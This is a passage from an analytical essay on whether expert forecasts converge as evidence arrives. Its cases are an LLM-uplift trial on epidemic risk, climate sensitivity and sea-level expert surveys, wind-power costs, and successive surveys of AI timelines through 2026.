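It is harder to tell whether forecasters moved as far as they had said they would. They had considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of the LLM group succeeded, their median forecast of an epidemic would be 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group, it would be 0.7%, and if 50% did, it would be 1.3%. The real result was close to the first case, and the panel's 0.2% was close to 0.3%, so the panel did roughly what it had said. But these medians could hide individuals who moved much too far or not at all. They also fit poorly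 with what forecasters expected beforehand. The median forecaster had predicted 27% success with LLMs, which should go with a risk nearer 0.7% than 0.3%. Part of the mismatch may come from the internet group, which forecasters had expected to do better than the hypothetical trial assumed.

A small update was appropriate in any case. The percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 people and four among 77, so the true success rate with LLMs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The trial is good evidence against the 27% the panel had expected, but it was too small to rule out that the models nearly doubled a beginner's chances.

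The forecasts of an epidemic also became much less spread out, making this one of the few cases where researchers have watched forecasts of a catastrophe converge after a near-term question was settled. But the forecasters saw each other's predictions as well as the trial's results, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two. A better design would have shown the predictions to only half of the forecasters. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, still not far from everyone else's, so relying only on this group would have led to much the same view of the risk.

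The panel agreed even more closely about what would happen if someone repeated the trial in 2026. The median forecast was that 7% of the LLM group would succeed, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall inside that range. Even if the true rate were 7%, the chance of getting exactly five would be about 18%.

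## Climate: the same questions put to experts over decades

Climate scientists have argued for more than a century about how much the planet will warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles, whereas epidemiologists in 2020 faced new questions every week. Official estimates of this warming go back to 1979 and formal surveys of experts to the 1990s, so we can see how forecasts changed as evidence came in over several decades.

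Convergence among experts can mean three different things, each of which has happened somewhere in climate science, though rarely together. Suppose one expert expects 2°C of warming and another expects 4°C, each give or take 1°C. Their central estimates might move closer while both stay as unsure as before. Or both might become surer of their own figure, which narrows the uncertainty but leaves them further from agreement. There may also be fewer dissenters, because someone who expected almost no warming has changed her mind, retired, or stopped being invited to take part.

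### Estimates of climate sensitivity since 1979

Climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause once the climate had settled, which can take thousands of years. In 1979 a report led by the US meteorologist Jules Charney put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. According to *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (Forster, Hausfather and colleagues, 2020), Charney relied largely on the world's first two global climate models, which gave 2°C and 4°C. Since then the main estimates have come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC calls a range "likely" if it has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value.

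| Assessment | Likely range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| IPCC fourth assessment, 2007 | 2.0–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC fifth assessment, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| Review by an international team, 2020 | 2.6–4.1°C | 1.5°C |
| IPCC sixth assessment, 2021 | 2.5–4.0°C | 1.5°C |

The middle of the range has stayed close to 3°C throughout. The uncertainty did not shrink for more than thirty years, then halved.

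These conclusions come from committees and could hide a lot of disagreement among their members. Interviews with individuals show that disagreement better. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published the estimates of 16 US climate scientists, one of whom expected a doubling of CO2 to warm the planet by only about 0.3°C. Both men later worked with Zickfeld and colleagues on a similar study, *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), which reports face-to-face interviews with 14 leading scientists.

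The 14 experts still disagreed widely. Their median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050, under a moderate rise in greenhouse gases, ran from 0.8°C to 1.8°C. Each expert also gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, and for some pairs these ranges did not overlap. In those pairs, one expert gave less than a 25% chance to the range that the other gave a 50% chance.

The experts agreed more on a vaguer question. Thirteen of the 14 gave at least even odds that high emissions would commit the climate to a "basic state change." The climate scientist James Annan objected on the blog julesandjames (2010) that nobody had clearly defined such a change. If he was right, the experts may have had different events in mind.

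Four of the 14 had also taken part in the 1995 study, and all four had raised their estimates of climate sensitivity, one of them by a lot, according to Carbon Commentary's *Are standard estimates of 'climate sensitivity' too low?* (2010). Four people are too few to show a trend, but dropout can't explain the change because the comparison uses the same people. Their estimates would be expected to move in the same direction if they interpreted the evidence of those fifteen years in roughly the same way.

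Annan thought the experts had interpreted the evidence badly. He and a colleague had argued that a sensitivity above 4.5°C had less than a 5% chance, and he complained that the experts "still stick to these old discredited results." Ten of the 14 put the chance above 17%, and the others gave 7%, 10%, 12% and 15% (Knappenberger 2010, *‘Tipping Points’*). The 2020 review put it at 6–18%, depending on the method. That range is a little higher than Annan's figure, but it includes the four lowest estimates, and the other ten were near its upper end or above it, so the later evidence favored Annan more than the majority on this point.

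Nobody in the 2010 study gave an estimate anywhere near 0.3°C, but that is not evidence of convergence. Because the interviewers chose whom to ask, the surveys can't show whether the dissenters changed their minds. Zickfeld and colleagues wanted a range of mainstream opinion, which is a sensible aim for a study of 14 people. Knappenberger, writing on a free-market energy blog, complained that none of the 14 had worked on research pointing to a very low sensitivity. Annan, on the other hand, complained that three of them were co-authors of a single paper he considered overhyped.

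### What finally narrowed the range

New evidence widened the IPCC's range again in 2013. Scientists had begun to estimate climate sensitivity from recorded warming, and these estimates were around 2°C, while models and studies of the underlying processes pointed to the upper half of Charney's range. The additional data increased the disagreement until researchers understood why the methods gave different results.

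Uneven ocean warming was a large part of the explanation. The pattern of warming affects clouds, and in recent decades it has probably held temperatures down more than it will later. The thermometer record is therefore good evidence against a very low sensitivity but poor evidence against a high one. *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, set out what each kind of evidence could show. "Very likely" here means at least a 90% chance.

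| Evidence | Central estimate | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical processes, such as cloud behavior | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Warming since the 1800s | 2.5–3.5°C | above 2.2°C | above 1.8°C |
| Climates of the distant past | 3.3–3.4°C | below 4.5°C | above 1.5°C |
| Models checked against observed changes | 2.4–3.3°C | – | 1.5–5.0°C |
| All combined | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C |

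The combined range is narrower than any of the others because different kinds of evidence rule out different values, and some independently rule out the same ones. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to a sensitivity above 4.5°C. Satellite data on clouds and evidence from the last ice age might each be three times as probable if the sensitivity is lower than that. Either one alone would lower her odds to 1 to 12, or about 8%. If the two are independent, together they would lower her odds to 1 to 36, or under 3%.

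The last ice age was the best single piece of evidence against high climate sensitivity. It was about 3–7°C colder than today, and a very sensitive climate would have cooled more. A sensitivity below 2°C would require clouds to dampen warming overall, which now looks very unlikely. Uncertainty about how clouds respond to warming fell by about half between 2013 and 2021.

All 14 experts in the 2010 interviews named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty, and most expected only modest progress over the next twenty years. The width of the IPCC's range fell from 2.5°C to 1.5°C in the eleven years after the interviews, which suggests that the experts were too pessimistic, although a committee's range is not the same as an individual's uncertainty.

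Combining several kinds of evidence also helps with people who distrust one of them. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides for a talk by Morgan, describes what happens when an interviewer points out that an expert's answer conflicts with the work of "Group X." Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and adjusts his answer. More often he knows it and discounts it, because he doubts how the group calibrates its instrument. An expert like that has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for everything Group X publishes, so more of it won't change his answer. The 2020 review therefore tested the effect of leaving out each kind of evidence in turn or changing the statistical method. Its 90% range of 2.3–4.7°C widened to 2.0–5.7°C. Someone who rejects all evidence from ice ages should still find Charney's lowest values implausible, but would have less reason to exclude the highest ones.

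Climate models did not converge. Sensitivity varied more among the models built for the 2021 report than among the previous generation, partly because some groups had corrected known errors in how their models represented clouds. The IPCC stopped using the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence, so its range could narrow while the models' range widened. It had good reasons for the change, although leaving out conflicting estimates can itself produce agreement. Most models with a sensitivity above 5°C show more warming since the 1970s than occurred, and the few that researchers have tested on ancient climates also simulated those climates poorly.

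The range may still be narrowing as its upper end falls. In 2026, *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* used satellite measurements of the amount of ice in clouds to revise the likely range from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C.

### Sea level: better science, wider ranges

Forecasts of sea level moved in the opposite direction. Their largest uncertainty is how much ice Greenland and Antarctica will lose. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) put the same questions to the same experts twice, which is rare in this field. Fourteen experts answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered again in 2012 without looking at their earlier replies.

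Some experts said their views had changed, but the combined forecast was almost identical. The central estimate for West Antarctica barely changed, but the upper limit increased from 10.5 to 16.9 millimeters of sea level rise a year by 2100, because more experts now thought that part of the ice sheet could become unstable this century.

One result depended heavily on how Bamber and Aspinall combined the answers. They asked experts twice, two years apart, whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. When all experts had equal weight, the group put the chance of a long-term trend at about 60% both times, but when those who had done well on test questions had more weight, the figure rose from 34% in the first survey to 50% in the second. There were only four test questions, so a few experts with high scores may account for most of the shift.

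Bamber ran another survey in 2018 with a new panel of 22 experts. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes it. The table shows the experts' estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100.

| Survey | Assumed warming by 2100 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 3.5°C | 29 cm | 10–84 cm |
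| 2018, lower scenario | 2°C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| 2018, higher scenario | 5°C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |

The surveys assumed different amounts of warming, so the rows are not directly comparable. But experts in 2018 were slightly less certain about the ice under 2°C of warming than experts in 2012 were under 3.5°C, even though less warming should make the ice easier to predict. Halfway between the two 2018 scenarios, the median would be about 38 cm and the upper end about 130 cm, both well above the 2012 figures.

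A larger pair of surveys found something similar. In *Expert assessment of sea-level rise by AD 2100 and AD 2300* (2014), experts gave typical likely ranges of 0.7–1.2 meters by 2100 and 2.0–3.0 meters by 2300 for a high-emissions scenario. The same team asked again about five years later, and 106 experts answered. In *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300*, Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020) report likely ranges of 0.63–1.32 meters by 2100 and 1.67–5.61 meters by 2300. They describe the 2100 forecasts as similar to the old ones, but the 2300 range was almost four times as wide.

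The experts' comments point in particular to an idea proposed in several influential studies, that the breakup of floating ice shelves could expose cliffs of ice too tall to support their own weight, which would then collapse one after another. Nobody had needed to include this in a forecast before. An expert who had never considered it and now gives it a 10% chance should widen her range, even if everything else she has learned makes her more confident. The earlier ranges were probably too narrow, so the wider ones may well be an improvement.

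Ten years of observations might not be enough to narrow the forecasts again. Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the ice sheets' annual contribution to sea level would rise in a straight line from 0.9 millimeters to its value in 2100. The ice would then add about 12 millimeters in the first ten years on their median path and about 18 on the path to 84 cm, a difference satellites can detect. But an ice sheet that starts to collapse in 2060 might follow the median path until then, so ten years on that path would not rule out the high forecasts.

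Experts can also agree while their ranges widen. In both surveys by Horton's team, the experts as a group gave a similar chance (42%, then 45%) that high emissions would raise sea level by more than 0.98 meters this century. The IPCC's fifth assessment had implied 17%. That gap did not close in five years, though many of the experts must have known the IPCC's reasons well.

### Wind power and the cost of being surprised

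Forecasts of energy costs can be checked much sooner than forecasts about ice sheets. In 2015 Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed 163 experts on wind power, who expected its cost to fall by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050. The cost fell much faster. In a new survey by Wiser's team in 2020, 140 experts expected a further drop of 37–49% by 2050, which would make wind power in 2050 about half as expensive as the earlier group had predicted.

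That is a big revision, but most of it came from a lower starting cost. If the cost was 100 at the first survey, a fall of 38% would leave 62 in 2050, and the revised forecast was half that, or 31. A 43% fall from the second survey onward reaches 31 only if the cost had already dropped to about 54 by then. The experts had accepted that wind power was now cheap, yet they expected roughly the same percentage decline as before, over a slightly shorter period. They may have been right, if the easiest savings had already happened. Or they may have corrected the estimate that had proved wrong without changing the reasoning that produced it.

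Simple statistical models did better than experts on this kind of question. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared old forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The models extended past cost trends, and their 90% ranges contained the true figure much more often than the experts' ranges did. Almost all the forecasts, from both models and experts, underestimated progress. Forecasters in the XPT made the opposite error, expecting far too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture.

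### A bet and a conversion

The people in these surveys mostly accepted the same basic science. Open opponents are a harder test of whether forecasts converge, and in 2005 Annan found two who were willing to bet. Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, Russian solar physicists, believed that the Sun drives the climate and that declining solar activity would soon cool the Earth. They bet Annan $10,000 that the average global temperature in 2012–2017 would be lower than in 1998–2003.

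The earlier period included the exceptionally hot year of 1998, which helped the physicists, but the later period was still clearly warmer. Annan won, but the physicists did not pay.

The result counted against the physicists' theory, but the terms of the bet did not commit the losers to changing their beliefs. They could still have concluded that the cooling was late, like the experts in Tetlock's study who kept pushing back their deadlines.

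Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, changed his mind about global warming. He had doubted the existing temperature records because many weather stations were badly placed, growing cities heated nearby thermometers, and researchers had used only some of the available stations. He assembled about a dozen scientists to build a new record that dealt with these problems. In 2011 he announced that the warming was real and that earlier estimates had been correct. A year later, in the *New York Times*, he called himself a "converted skeptic" and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

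Muller's result agreed with what other groups had published for years, but doing the analysis himself made him trust the data more. Like Morgan's expert who discounts Group X, he had doubted the quality of the evidence, and he had no rival theory to give up.

Other skeptics did not follow him. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had documented badly placed weather stations in the United States, had promised to accept whatever Muller's project found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results came out, he rejected them and criticized the methods. Like the participants in the 2023 AI study, Watts had said in advance what would change his mind, but he did not change it when the results arrived.

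### Has warming accelerated?

Scientists who agree that humans are heating the planet still dispute whether the warming has sped up. In *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023), James Hansen, a former head of a NASA climate institute, and his colleagues argued that the rate had risen from 0.18°C per decade in 1970–2010 to at least 0.27°C per decade after 2010, and they put climate sensitivity at 4.8°C. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that the planet was warming steadily, about as models had predicted, and that this was bad enough.

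According to Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, the planet was warmer than in preindustrial times by 1.48°C in 2023, 1.60°C in 2024 and 1.47°C in 2025. Each side could find support in these numbers. El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had helped raise temperatures in 2023 and 2024, so a drop was to be expected in 2025 as its effect faded. But even without El Niño, 2025 was about as hot as 2023.

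Year-to-year noise makes the question hard to settle. If annual temperatures scatter around the trend by about 0.1°C, a trend measured over *n* years has a standard error of roughly

0.1 × √(12 / *n*³) °C per year

After ten years, the uncertainty in the measured warming rate is 0.11°C per decade, which is more than the difference between 0.18 and 0.27. After twenty years it is 0.04, small enough to tell the two rates apart. Removing the effects of El Niño could halve the scatter, in which case about thirteen years would be enough. Telling the rates apart is harder with real temperatures, because one warm year tends to follow another.

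In 2024 Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues found no detectable surge in most temperature records through 2023. They also calculated that the rate of warming would have to rise by at least 55% to be detectable. Hansen's figures imply a rise of at least 50%, so the failure to detect one was weak evidence against him. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf then subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun. They reported in 2026, with more than 98% confidence, that warming had accelerated, and they put the rate over the most recent ten years at around 0.35°C per decade. The result depends on subtracting the right amount for El Niño, but it strengthens the case for Hansen's view of the speed of warming.

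Signs of this appeared before 2023. Forster and colleagues estimated in their IPCC chapter that the Earth gained heat at 0.50 watts per square meter in 1971–2006 and 0.79 in 2006–2018.

Experts could agree that warming is accelerating and still disagree about how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases, because air pollution also affects temperature. Particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, which offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases. As governments clean up the air, including through the stricter limits on sulfur in ship fuel that began in 2020, this cooling effect weakens. Hansen thinks the particles had been offsetting a lot of warming, and therefore that the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC believes.

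Climate models with very different sensitivities can match the temperature record since the 1800s because the cooling effect of particles in the air is uncertain. The IPCC's best estimate is that human activity has added 2.72 watts per square meter of heating since 1750, after subtracting 1.1 for this cooling. The cooling could be as high as 1.7 or as low as 0.4, which would make the total 2.1 or 3.4. To explain the same observed warming, the climate would have to be about 1.6 times as sensitive with the lower total as with the higher one, even before counting the heat that the oceans have absorbed.

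Hansen and Mann could therefore agree on every annual temperature and still disagree about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Direct measurements of how particles affect clouds would help more than additional years of temperature data. The sulfur limits on ship fuel offer a partial test because they cut pollution suddenly and on a known date. If the limits explain most of the recent acceleration in warming, the extra warming from them should level off once the climate has adjusted, unless other pollution keeps falling too. The comparison probably needs another ten years of data, including the 2026 temperature, which will not be final until January 2027.

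## How far AI forecasts have moved

AI forecasters have had several large surprises since 2023, and their forecasts have moved a good deal, mostly toward faster progress. It is harder to establish whether the forecasts have also moved closer together, because most surveys have different respondents each time.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third round. In the fall of 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals responded. All three rounds asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The organizers fitted a curve to each person's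 answers and averaged the curves.

The average curve reached 50% in 2061 in the 2016 survey, in 2060 in the 2022 survey, and in 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved one year earlier over the first six years, then thirteen years earlier in about one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

Forecasts for narrower tasks hardly changed. For the 32 tasks in both of the last two surveys, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. A one-year shift in these tasks does not seem to justify a thirteen-year shift in the final milestone. Researchers may have decided that the remaining steps would follow each other quickly, or the excitement of 2023 may have most affected answers to the vaguest question.

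The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the year's events did. Another group in the same survey forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and their average curve reached 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be close to the one for tasks, but the two are 69 years apart. The answer format also affected forecasts. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the headline dates depend on judgment calls about how to fit and pool the answers. The shift toward earlier dates is more trustworthy than any of the dates, since even the 34-year forecast is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

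Individual forecasts remained very far apart in 2023, and none of this shows that researchers came to agree. Grace and colleagues' chart has a narrower band around the 2023 average than around the 2022 one, but they explain that the larger sample only made the estimate of the average more precise. The distance between the pooled 10% and 50% dates shrank from 31 years (2029 to 2060) to 20 (2027 to 2047), but a pooled curve mixes people's own uncertainty with their disagreement, as in the COVID-19 surveys. Many respondents may not have realized how much they disagreed, since 44% thought their view of the timing differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's and only 10% thought it differed a lot.

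### The same panel, nine months apart

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey designed to follow the same people over time. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people who work in industry and policy. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

In the first wave, panelists forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade," such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability to each level, and weighting the levels by these probabilities gives an average level for each person.

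The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. The table shows the average forecasts from its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which compares the answers of people who responded both times.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
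| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half because both groups moved in the same direction and superforecasters moved further. The gap between experts and the public grew. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 as the most likely in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

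Dropout cannot explain these changes, but chance might explain the narrowing. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more and 11% fell by more. Those shares suggest that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With at most 60 superforecasters in the comparison, the extra 0.19 by which they moved is only about one and a half standard errors. The levels are also just ranks, so the step from 7 to 8 may not be as big as the step from 8 to 9.

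The reasons for the movement are also uncertain. It is more likely that both groups read the events of those nine months as signs of faster progress than that they simply influenced each other. The superforecasters could have seen the experts' higher forecasts, because the institute publishes each wave's results, but mutual influence alone should have lowered the experts' forecasts, which rose instead.

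### What the panel expects, and what the questions mean

The spring 2026 wave also asked about AGI, defined as an AI system on sale to the public that costs no more than five times as much as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system had to be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

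The experts' median answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because they give an 80% chance of reaching the milestone this century and, if it is reached, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. The overall chance passes 50% around 2057. Both figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers. The post announcing the results also describes the milestone in a footnote as beating the *top* human performance on most such work, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

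Critics found a more serious problem in how the institute had reported an earlier question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as closest to reality. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. The institute initially reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is almost certain of moderate progress would still answer 20% if she expects a fifth of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, so the answers can't be used to work out how likely experts think rapid progress is. The institute corrected its report after the critics pointed this out.

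One forecast from the spring wave, about METR's time horizon, had a clearer meaning and a quick result. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

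The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. A few weeks earlier, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, had estimated that it was doubling every four or four and a half months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Apparently, most panelists had noticed the latest results but had not based their forecasts on the recent trend.

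Forecasters in the same wave predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question and on AGI, but they expected AI to have less overall impact. LEAP's two groups therefore do not divide neatly into believers and skeptics, whereas the XPT's groups seemed to.

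### Forecasts against events

Forecasts about AI in 2025 had mixed results. Epoch AI, a research group, scored 421 people's answers to a survey that the AI Digest, an educational website, opened around the end of 2024. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were much more confident of rapid progress than most AI researchers. The first five rows of the table cover tests of AI models.

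| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
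| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted two of the five test results almost exactly, and were too cautious on two and too optimistic on one. Their worst errors were on revenue, which grew much faster than they expected, and public concern, which grew much more slowly. An outdated starting figure explains a little of the revenue error. Actual revenue was already around $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

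These results barely help an onlooker choose between short and long timelines, because respondents who expected machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives a reason that applies to many cruxes. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AI will match people. Much of their disagreement is about how closely test scores track progress toward that goal, so they could agree on every row about tests in the table without changing their dates.

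LEAP's forecasters, who came from a broader range of backgrounds, were further off. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of the post noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% was five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The result was still a surprise, but a smaller one than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

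In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, compared a wider set of forecasts with events. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

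Todd had argued for short timelines and chose which forecasts to review, so the list may favor that side. It does include overestimates, such as his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026, which looks too high. He also agrees with the more cautious forecasters that AI has had no large effect so far on economic output or employment. Underestimation is strongest for technical tests, where several groups made the same mistake on several measures. These errors are not independent, as with the XPT's questions on AI tests.

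One of Todd's explanations is that forecasters who think in percentage points tend to expect too little just as a test score begins to climb. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has gained two points, but it has also doubled. From 10%, another two-point gain would take it to 12%, while another doubling would take it to 20%. Todd also says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, and he often chose a forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This was a sensible hedge on any single question, but when the fast trend continued, it made many forecasts wrong in the same direction.

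The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve such a problem by about 2050. Todd reports that a further round in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers, put the date at about 2054. AI solved one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

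Forecasters were still surprised when the event was only months away. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. That forecast scores −3.0 on the logarithmic scale, while a forecast of 50% would have scored −0.7. This alone would not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Alexander presents it as part of a years-long run of underestimates, though he reports that some experts see no special problem with AI forecasts.

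The result helps distinguish between members of LEAP. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Someone who had trusted these two groups equally should now favor the optimists by at least 2.7 to 1 on questions of this kind. The ratio is probably higher, because the event came fourteen years before the deadline.

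### Two forecasters who publish their revisions

Surveys rarely show why a particular person changed their forecast, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters publish their dates several times a year with reasons. They forecast the arrival of an "automated coder," the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

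Both forecasts moved by roughly a year and a half in three months, but the gap between them shrank only from a little over two years to about two. The two men work together, use the same model and read the same evidence. They resemble the Bayesians with a shared likelihood ratio, who can revise their forecasts a great deal without converging.

Some of Kokotajlo's revision came from new data and some from a change in how he interpreted the data. The AI Futures Project reports that he and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because a new model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone would bring his forecast date forward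 by about six months. A skeptic could accept every measurement behind the revision and still reject the lower requirement.

By August the group had added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "uplift," the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

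Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every 5 months. That implies a wait of 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months, until the spring of 2028. The date depends on the current uplift, which is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its method made these figures too low. Starting from 1.2 would add nearly a year to the wait.

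According to the AI Futures Project, all three methods gave similar dates, and its forecasts became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak support, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The group also clarified in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown imposed by governments would not count as evidence against those forecasts.

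A better test compares events with the group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, which describes AI automating AI research within a few years. In early 2026 the forecasters judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. In August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The scenario's biggest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, which was also the biggest numerical error the AI Digest's respondents made.

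### The 2023 cruxes in December 2026

Those forecasters explained their revisions afterward, whereas the 22 participants in the 2023 study of AI risk said in advance how the answer to each of their crux questions would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Most of those questions run until about 2030, but the one on mathematics already has an answer. The question was whether an AI system would be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Millennium problem or an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list. Under the written criteria, AI had to have supplied the key pieces of a solution, as judged by a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy. Navier–Stokes is on the Millennium list, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists.

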